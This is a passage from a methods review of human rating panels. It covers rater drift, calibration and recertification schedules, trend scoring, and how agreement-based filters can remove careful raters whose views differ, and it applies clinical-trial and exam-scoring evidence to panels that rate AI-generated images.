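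Choi and Wolfe's explanation is that raters who fail calibration don't get to score, so the monitoring essays don't measure their accuracy on bad days. This explains the result better than the idea that training taught raters to pass the test. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time on half of all days and 60% on the other half, and calibration catches every bad day. The rater averages 70% on calibration but 80% on monitoring. If training turns all the bad days into good ones, calibration accuracy rises to 80% and monitoring accuracy doesn't change, but the rater benefits by being able to score every day.

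Experience helped these new raters, whereas Palermo found no benefit from earlier projects. Both findings can be true if people learn most of what they need in their first weeks, or if what they learn on one project doesn't help much on the next. Good examples may also replace some of the experience. Before they had received any training or seen the rubric, the experienced teachers in Davis (2014) scored a speaking test about as consistently as raters in real language tests, possibly because they had heard example responses. Training then improved their agreement with each other and with the reference scores.

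Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tested whether telling raters about their drift corrects it. While raters scored an exam essay, the researchers estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the table leaders, who explained them to the raters. The raters' severities moved towards the average. But the planned comparison with a group that received no feedback failed, and the researchers suspected contamination, which usually means that the comparison group had learned some of what it wasn't supposed to know.

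So it isn't clear that the feedback caused the change. Even if it did, moving towards the average isn't always an improvement. If most of a panel has become too lenient, feedback based on the panel's average will push the remaining accurate raters to be too lenient as well. Feedback based on reference scores avoids this.

### Schedules in clinical trials

In many psychiatric trials, the main outcome is a rater's score of how ill a patient is, based on an interview. Raters may see the same patient months apart, so trials often specify how to keep scoring consistent.

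*Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* (Peters, Hardy and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial with 300 patients at five sites and assessments over two years. Raters need more than 80% agreement before they start. Second raters then score recorded interviews, and the raters repeat the agreement exercise every four to six months. To catch typing errors, staff separately compare the main outcome with the paper record for 20% of patients, and if more than 5% of the entries are wrong, they check at least half.

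Other trials and patient studies use different schedules. In *Study protocol for a single-blind, parallel-group, randomized, controlled superiority trial*, raters practise on videos twice a year and repeat their initial training if their total score is more than 10% off the reference. Raters for *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* repeated their reliability exercise after every 20 new patients at a site. For *PTSD course and predictors in a 15 year longitudinal cohort*, a second rater scored a random 15% of recorded interviews each month. The intervals vary so much that they were probably chosen more for convenience than from evidence about how fast raters drift. Counting patients rather than months has an advantage on a busy panel, because a rater who scores 1,000 images in a month has more opportunity to drift than one who scores 50, but it doesn't address forgetting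 during a long break.

Trials also protect against drift by assigning patients to treatments at random and not telling raters who got which. If raters become more severe halfway through, both groups' scores change by about the same amount, so the difference between the groups barely changes. An image panel can get the same protection by mixing all the models' images in random order. If the panel rates model A in January and model B in June, any drift in between will look like a difference between the models.

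### Certified raters who disagree

Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, note that well-trained raters often give the same patient a broad range of total scores. They compared pairs of ratings from five depression trials. The 397 raters at the trial sites and the 42 independent raters had all passed training and certification. An independent rater scored each interview from its recording, without seeing the site rater's score. The two scores differed by more than six points on a 0-to-60 scale in 249 of 3,736 interviews (6.7%).

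Both scores came from the same interview, so the disagreement might well have been greater if the second rater had interviewed the patient again. Scores usually differed because raters hadn't followed the scoring rules or had kept the interview too short. Certification had shown that they could apply the rules, but not that they would do so when they were busy.

Raters whose scores were often far off got a telephone call to go over their mistakes. Almost all of them agreed better with the independent raters afterwards, and the trials removed three whose rating couldn't be corrected. Some improvement would have happened anyway, because people who stand out for large errors have usually had some bad luck. It would have been a fairer test to call a random half of these raters and compare them with the rest.

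The same data show how easily an organiser could mistake a change in the material for drift. Just before treatment, 6.8% of the paired scores were more than six points apart, and the ICC was 0.83. After treatment began, the share was 6.3%, but the ICC was 0.95. The raters had hardly improved. The ICC rose because patients had to be fairly ill to enter a trial, so their scores started close together and spread out as some of them recovered. On an image panel, alpha will tend to fall as better models push the scores closer together.

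### Recertification after one and three years

The most direct evidence on recertification comes from children's mental health services in Ontario. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012), practitioners scored ten written case histories on eight scales, such as behaviour at school and at home. To become certified, they had to agree with the reference scores 80% of the time on each scale. One year and three years later, they scored ten more cases.

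For the 315 practitioners trained by a central team, the total score's average correlation with the reference was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. On individual scales, the correlation for behaviour towards others fell from 0.953 to 0.885 and then recovered to 0.945, while the one for school rose from 0.956 to 0.982. Barwick and colleagues concluded that their raters did not need yearly recertification and supported a change to every two years.

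That seems reasonable, but the study can't show that raters would have been fine without recertification. Those who took the three-year test had also taken the one-year test, which may have refreshed their memory. Only 193 of the 315 took the three-year test, as did only 32 of another 140 practitioners trained by their own organisations. Perhaps those who dropped out had drifted more. Correlations also can't detect whether a practitioner has become uniformly more severe.

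Raters also agree more easily on written cases than on real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for case data. On an image panel, a recertification test made of clear-cut examples would likewise overstate how well raters agree in their real work. None of these studies randomly assigned raters to recertification or no recertification, so nobody knows how much of the stability came from recertification.

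### Thirty years of eye photographs

Grading retinal photographs for damage from diabetes is the clinical work most similar to an image panel's. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* (Lorenzi, Braffett and colleagues, 2015) describes how one study, which began with 1,441 patients in 1983, kept its grades comparable. Two trained graders independently assess each eye, and a third settles large disagreements. Every year, the graders regrade a fixed set of about 100 pairs of photographs that covers all degrees of damage.

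In 2013, the new grade matched the old one exactly in 66% of cases and was within one level in 92%. The weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.80, in line with earlier years, so the grading was about as repeatable as before. But kappa doesn't measure whether the grades mostly changed in one direction, as they would if the graders had become more severe.

Consistency varied widely in other studies of eye images. In *Automated vs. human evaluation of corneal staining*, graders who saw the same pictures again after six to eight weeks had a kappa of only 0.46 with their own earlier grades. In *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, UK readers deciding whether premature babies needed treatment had a weighted kappa of 0.95 with their own earlier decisions but a kappa of only 0.33 with each other. These readers hadn't drifted,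 but they had never shared a standard, so a recertification test that compared them only with their own past answers would have passed them all.

Lorenzi and colleagues also describe the switch from film to digital cameras in 2011. Brightness and colour varied much more in the digital photographs, which could have changed the grades even if the patients' eyes had not changed. The grading centre photographed the same eyes on film and digitally, developed software to even out the brightness and colour, and switched only when the grades were comparable. An image panel moving to new screens or rating software could likewise rate a few hundred images on both the old and new setups, and switch only when the ratings are comparable.

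### Trend scoring

Exam boards use a similar method when they reuse a question in a later year. If the average score goes up, either the students have improved or the raters have become more lenient. In trend scoring, the later year's raters also score some of the earlier year's answers, mixed in with the new ones. The old answers are the same, so a change in their scores must come from the raters.

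The organiser has to choose which old answers to use. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe samples with equal numbers from each score category, samples in proportion to the old scores, and mixtures of the two. Taking equal numbers from each category includes enough rare scores, but it can make scoring appear to have drifted when it hasn't.

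Suppose 800 of 1,000 images deserve a pass and 200 a fail, and raters are right 90% of the time in both years. In the first year they pass 740 images, of which 20 are mistakes, and fail 260, of which 80 are mistakes. The organiser picks 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails for rescoring in the second year. About 88 of the passes pass again, and about 35 of the fails now pass, because many of those were good images failed by mistake. The pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to 61%, so the raters appear to have become more lenient although they have not changed. The two years' ratings agree on 77% of the sample, whereas they would agree on about 82% of randomly chosen images.

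The remedy is to weight the results by how common each old score was. Here, passes count for 74% and fails for 26%:

$$0.74 \times 0.878 + 0.26 \times 0.346 = 0.74$$

This is the original pass rate, so the false drift disappears. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this reweighting gives both percent agreement and the usual test of averages the right expected values, though the ordinary significance tests may still be wrong. Kappa can also come out too high or too low simply because of which old answers the organiser picked, as McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) found in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*.

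### A panel that sees better images every year

Suppose a panel scores realism from 1 to 5. Each year it rates 200 images from that year's best model. From 2025 on, it also rescores the 200 images from 2024, hidden among the new ones. The figures here are invented.

| Year | New images | 2024 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

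The 2024 images are the same files as before, but their average rating has fallen by 0.7 points. With three ratings per image and a random error of 0.7 points, the margin of error on that fall is only about ±0.08. By the panel's 2026 standard, the new images are 1 point better than the old ones. Judging by the new images alone, we would conclude that models had improved by only 0.3 points in two years.

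The organiser might add 0.7 to the 2026 scores to put them on the 2024 scale. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists this kind of adjustment among the possible corrections for exams. It works only if the panel's severity has increased by the same amount for all images, which the organiser can test by rescoring the 2025 images in 2026. The 2024 images' average score fell by 0.4 between 2025 and 2026, so if the increase is uniform, the 2025 images' average should fall from 3.2 to 2.8.

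Suppose they fall only to 3.0. Raters have then become harsher on the older images in particular, perhaps because they now penalise mangled hands more, and the 2025 model rarely drew them. Adding up the yearly improvements gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 points, while the direct comparison gives 1.0. Both figures are valid under different standards, so the organiser should report which standard it used.

The panel's average can also change because raters join or leave. If the raters who worked in both 2024 and 2026 still give the old images a 3.0, the stricter standard came from the new members. Better training for newcomers would then help more than recertifying everyone.

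Raters who become more severe may also be more accurate. After seeing thousands of generated images, they may notice waxy skin that they overlooked in 2024. Real photographs can help distinguish sharper observation from general suspicion, because their correct score doesn't change over time. If the photographs still get 4.5 while the 2024 images fall to 2.3, the raters have probably become more observant, but if the photographs fall by 0.7 as well, the raters have become more suspicious of everything.

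This matters for recertification because the test's reference scores also become outdated. A test that still uses the 2024 scores may fail the most observant raters and pass those who have learned nothing since. Senior raters should rescore the test images from time to time without seeing the old reference scores. The organiser should keep the old scores because trend scoring depends on them.

The images also become less useful over time. Once the 2024 images average 1.5, their scores can't fall much further. Replacing a quarter of the set each year keeps it current and leaves enough old images to compare ratings from one year to the next.

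### What carries over to generated images

The methods transfer to image panels better than the specific numbers do. The GRE rubric and essays change little from year to year, so raters may safely go three days without calibration. A new image model can produce defects that nobody has seen before, which is a good reason to recalibrate the panel when the model arrives, however recently the raters last did so.

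Small panels also can't monitor individuals as closely as exam boards do. If the random error is 0.7 points, an organiser who wants an 80% chance of detecting that one rater has become 0.3 points more severe needs about 85 anchors before the change and another 85 after it. At three anchors a day per rater, each set takes 28 working days, so the drift may go unnoticed until the project is over. If all ten members of a panel drift together, the organiser can detect it from their combined anchors after about three days.

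## Experts, crowds and different publics: when higher agreement misleads

Entry tests, anchor items and recertification all compare raters' scores with a reference score. If an organiser removes the people who don't match it, those who remain will agree more with each other. But some of the people removed may have been careful raters who see the images differently.

Suppose ten careful raters decide whether each of 100 images is offensive. They agree on 80 images, but on the other 20 the same four people say the image is offensive and the other six say it isn't. Two raters picked at random then give the same answer 89% of the time. If the reference answers come from people who think like the six, a strict enough test removes the four, and agreement rises to 100%. The remaining raters are no more careful than before, and the organiser no longer knows that 40% of careful raters object to a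 fifth of the images.

Longer qualification tests can exclude more of the careful candidates who don't share the outlook behind the reference scores. Suppose candidates who share that outlook match the scores on 85% of items, equally careful candidates with a different outlook match them on 75%, and equal numbers of both apply. A ten-item test with a pass mark of eight admits 82% of the first group and 53% of the second, so the second group makes up 39% of the panel. A 50-item test with the same 80% pass mark admits 88% and 26%, and the second group's share falls to 23%. This happens because a longer test separates candidates with different match rates more reliably, whether the difference comes from care or opinion.

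### Whom agreement filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested agreement filters on two datasets, neither of which contains images. The organisers of each dataset had already identified the spammers, meaning careless or dishonest raters. In one dataset, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 people, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work on Mechanical Turk.

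The researchers ranked the raters by their average kappa with everyone else, and by two statistical methods, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-ranked. On the survey, no method at any cut-off classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Since removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, at least half of those removed must have been genuine. On the chatbot conversations, kappa and MACE classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of them. The best cut-off was only 2–4%, although 15% of the raters were spammers. Removing more raters moved the average scores away from those of the genuine raters.

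Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave the same answer nearly every time, and percent agreement can be higher for them than for careful raters. If 80% of all answers are "no", someone who always clicks "no" matches the other answers 80% of the time. Two careful raters who each say "no" to 80% of the items, but not always the same ones, might match only 75% of the time.

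Raters gave opinions in both datasets, so the results don't show that agreement filters fail on factual tasks such as counting fingers. The earlier organisers labelled spammers using their own checks, which may have misclassified some people.

### Photographers and the crowd

For *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu and colleagues compared their 11 freelance photographers with the crowd on 187 photographs, each with at least 592 crowd ratings. They first adjusted for differences in how the two groups used the scale. For example, a photograph with a crowd average of 50 out of 100 typically got about 46 from the photographers. After the adjustment, the crowd's average was within the photographers' 95% range for 137 photographs (73%).

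That range was generous, at about 13 points on either side of the photographers' average. If both groups had the same idea of quality, only about nine photographs would fall outside it by chance, or a few more because 11 people give only a rough estimate of the range, but 50 did. Adding more crowd raters would not have helped, because the typical difference between the groups levelled off at about 11 points once there were about 30 of them.

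The crowd scored 27 of the 50 photographs lower than the photographers did. Of those 27, 11 had a sharp subject against a blurred background, an artistic effect that the crowd treated as a defect. The crowd had some reason to, since the instructions listed lens blur as a fault to consider. Hosu and colleagues conclude that the differences don't prove that the crowd is less reliable, but they don't explain the other 39 photographs.

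An unfiltered crowd would probably have differed more from the experts. These raters had passed a quiz whose right answers came from the same 11 photographers, and the researchers had removed 68 people whose scores correlated too weakly with the crowd's averages. The 187 photographs were probably quiz questions, because the photographers had scored only 240 images and ordinary photographs got about 120 crowd ratings each. The disagreement about blur may have remained because the quiz counted up to three of the five possible answers as correct. A stricter quiz would have excluded more people who dislike blurred backgrounds, and the crowd would have appeared to agree more with the experts.

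Which group to trust depends on what the scores are for. A magazine's picture editor would want the photographers' scores, but a company needs to know if its customers dislike blurred backgrounds.

### How much expertise creative work requires

A group's average can be very reliable and still have little to do with what experts think. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, describe an earlier study in which 106 students and a group of experts scored poems for creativity. The students' average had a reliability of 0.94 and the experts' 0.83, yet the two averages had a correlation of only 0.22. If both groups had been judging the same thing, those reliabilities would have allowed a correlation of up to

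$$\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.83} = 0.88$$

Random error therefore explains very little of the gap. The students' reliability was high because there were many of them. A reliability of 0.94 for 106 students implies about 0.13 for one student, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Random groups of ten students averaged 0.58.

The students did better on short stories, where their ratings correlated at about 0.7 with those of ten professional writers. Kaufman and colleagues then recruited 41 people with some relevant knowledge, such as English teachers and students who did research on creativity. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the professionals'. Art students might likewise be an affordable substitute for professional illustrators on an image panel.

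The same substitution worked less well for mousetrap designs. First-year engineering students' creativity scores correlated at 0.52 with professional engineers' scores and at 0.96 with psychology students' scores. But there were only five mousetraps, so the 0.52 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.96.

Expertise also helped with generated images in *TangPoetryBench*. Before scoring a picture, raters tried to pick the poem it illustrated from four candidates. Experts were right 82.7% of the time and crowd raters 75.0%. If all the answers were independent, the 7.7-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±4 points. But only five people supplied the 664 expert ratings, so one unusually well-read expert could have widened the gap. The organisers also required raters to reach a minimum accuracy on this task, so an unfiltered crowd would probably have done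 worse.

Raters scored the pictures and agreed more about technical quality than about emotion or overall merit. The last column shows the result expected from two people clicking at random.

| Question | Levels | Scores within one level | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 3 | 90.9% | 78% |
| Visible AI errors | 4 | 84.8% | 63% |
| The poem's central image | 4 | 79.5% | 63% |
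| Emotion | 4 | 75.3% | 63% |
| Overall impression | 5 | 73.1% | 52% |

Part of the difference comes from the scales, because raters have little room to be more than one level apart on a three-level scale. On the four-level questions, which allow a fairer comparison, raters still agreed more about visible errors than about emotion, by 9.5 points. That gap is only a little larger than its margin of error, which is wide (roughly ±7.5 points) because only 230 of the 1,280 images had more than one rater, and nearly all of those had two. Each of the other 1,050 images had a single rater, so there is no way to tell how much its score reflects the picture and how much it reflects that person's taste.

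### Harm and representation

The largest study of how different groups rate generated images is about harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recruited 637 people from the US and the UK in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The raters saw 1,000 generated images with their prompts, and each image got roughly 30 ratings. They rated how harmful they found an image, and how harmful they thought other people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4.

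| Groups compared | Average harm to self | First group scores higher (self) | First group scores higher (others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% | 53% |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Each percentage is the chance that a random member of the first group gives a higher score than a random member of the second. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. Even the largest difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, 57% corresponds to a quarter of a standard deviation, and ethnicity would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Black and White raters' scores.

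Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals. Overall inter-rater reliability was 0.24, partly because Rastogi and colleagues had favoured images that split earlier raters. Black raters aged 18–27 were the most cohesive group and agreed with each other 39% more than with outsiders, though a value 39% higher than 0.24 is still only 0.33.

Small differences can still change the verdict on an image. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Among the 450 images that concerned bias, which were chosen to be contentious, they found 24 to 28 (5–6%) that a South Asian, Latinx or Black panel would probably call unsafe and a panel of other raters would call safe.

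The mixed panel differed more from raters trained in a safety policy, five of whom had judged each image earlier. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, found that for 25% of the images, most trained raters saw no harm but the mixed panel rated the image unsafe. Part of this gap comes from the calculation, which used the higher of each person's two harm scores. The researchers also didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't say whether training or background explains the rest. Either way, a qualification test that used the trained raters' labels as reference scores would fail many people for seeing harm, especially in images about bias.

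Where raters live also matters. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected over 65,000 ratings from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Raters saw real and generated pictures of six everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts, and said which regions had similar objects and backgrounds. Outsiders often accepted stereotypes that locals rejected, such as rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia. If Europeans had set the reference scores, African raters could have failed an anchor item for rejecting a stereotyped picture of an African street.

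Each picture had only one rater per region, so a disagreement about a single picture may reflect a difference between two individuals rather than between their regions. The evidence for regional differences is the pattern over thousands of pictures. Raters from different regions also agreed less about which of two images was more appealing than about which looked more like a third image, and they agreed least about appeal when both images were good.

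A panel can also agree because its members have similar backgrounds. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which measures stereotypes in generated images, used twelve student volunteers from the organisers' own research group. They scored images for 100 cases and judged whether each supposed stereotype was real. Because they came from the same group, they may well have heard of the same stereotypes and missed the same ones.

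### Questions with a checkable answer

The objection is much weaker for questions with a right answer, such as how many dogs a picture shows or whether a word is misspelled. Disagreement on such questions is mostly error, so removing people who are often wrong makes the scores more accurate. For example, the raters in *TangPoetryBench* who overlooked leaked text in about half the affected images were making errors rather than expressing a minority opinion.

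Raters from different regions can disagree even on a question that looks easy to check, such as whether the requested object is in the picture. When Hall and colleagues asked this, raters in Southeast Asia rejected some generated images of a "storefront in Southeast Asia" that outsiders accepted as storefronts, and there were similar disagreements over African cooking pots. Local raters sometimes even said that a real photograph of a cooking pot from their own region didn't show one.

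Hall and colleagues suggest that an organiser who wants uniform answers should define the object and give positive and negative examples. Answers can then be checked against the definition, but someone has to decide whose idea of a cooking pot it uses. Röttger and colleagues warn that such guidelines can leave out minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the writing.

The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish opinion from carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes raters who labelled political text in Setswana, a southern African language. They confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, because indirect criticism falls between the two. In later batches they began to confuse all the labels, and agreement dropped sharply. The paper treats the first pattern as a property of the language and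 the second as a sign that raters were labelling mechanically. If two people on an image panel disagree only about blurred backgrounds, they probably have different tastes, but disagreement about everything is a reason to check their work.

### Checks for matters of taste

An organiser who wants people's opinions can still use anchor items, but only ones with an undisputed answer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend supplementing filters based on people's answers with such questions and with data such as the time a rater spends. Rastogi and colleagues hid five plainly harmless images among about 50 others. One of the five was a photo of an Irish dog, generated from a prompt for one.

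A rater who clicks "not at all harmful" every time would pass all five of these checks. The researchers therefore also flagged raters who chose that answer more than 35 times, worked very fast or contradicted themselves. A person then read each flagged rater's answers and comments before deciding whether to exclude the rater, so raters with unusual views could stay if their comments showed they had looked at the images.

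Filtering on intra-rater consistency also protects people with unusual tastes, who can pass a repeated-item check if their tastes are stable. But the spammers whom Fleisig and colleagues could identify gave nearly fixed answers, so they would pass too. Organisers therefore also need a check for identical scores, like the one Hayashi and colleagues used.

A strict consistency limit can also remove people whose judgment has improved. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Both looked inconsistent, but they may have moved towards a shared standard.

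The remaining proposal is to report each group's scores separately. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model in which each group has its own right answer to every item, and raters are scored against their own group's answers. In a simulation of 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group, its estimates of their reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everybody.

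Ivey and colleagues tried the model only on simulated data and text, and their simulation assumed that all careful members of a group hold the same opinion, which was plainly not true of Rastogi and colleagues' raters. The method also needs enough ratings from each group. With five ratings per image and a minority of one in five, about a third of the images (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) would have no rating from the minority.

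Even simple group averages require many raters. Rastogi and colleagues had about six people from each ethnic group rate each image. If individual scores vary by about 1.1 points around a group's average for an image, six people can estimate that average only to within ±0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That is precise enough to compare groups over hundreds of images, but not to say that two groups disagree about a single image. A panel with three or five raters per image can at least publish all the scores, not just the majority decision, as Hall and colleagues advise, so readers can tell a 3–2 split from a unanimous decision.
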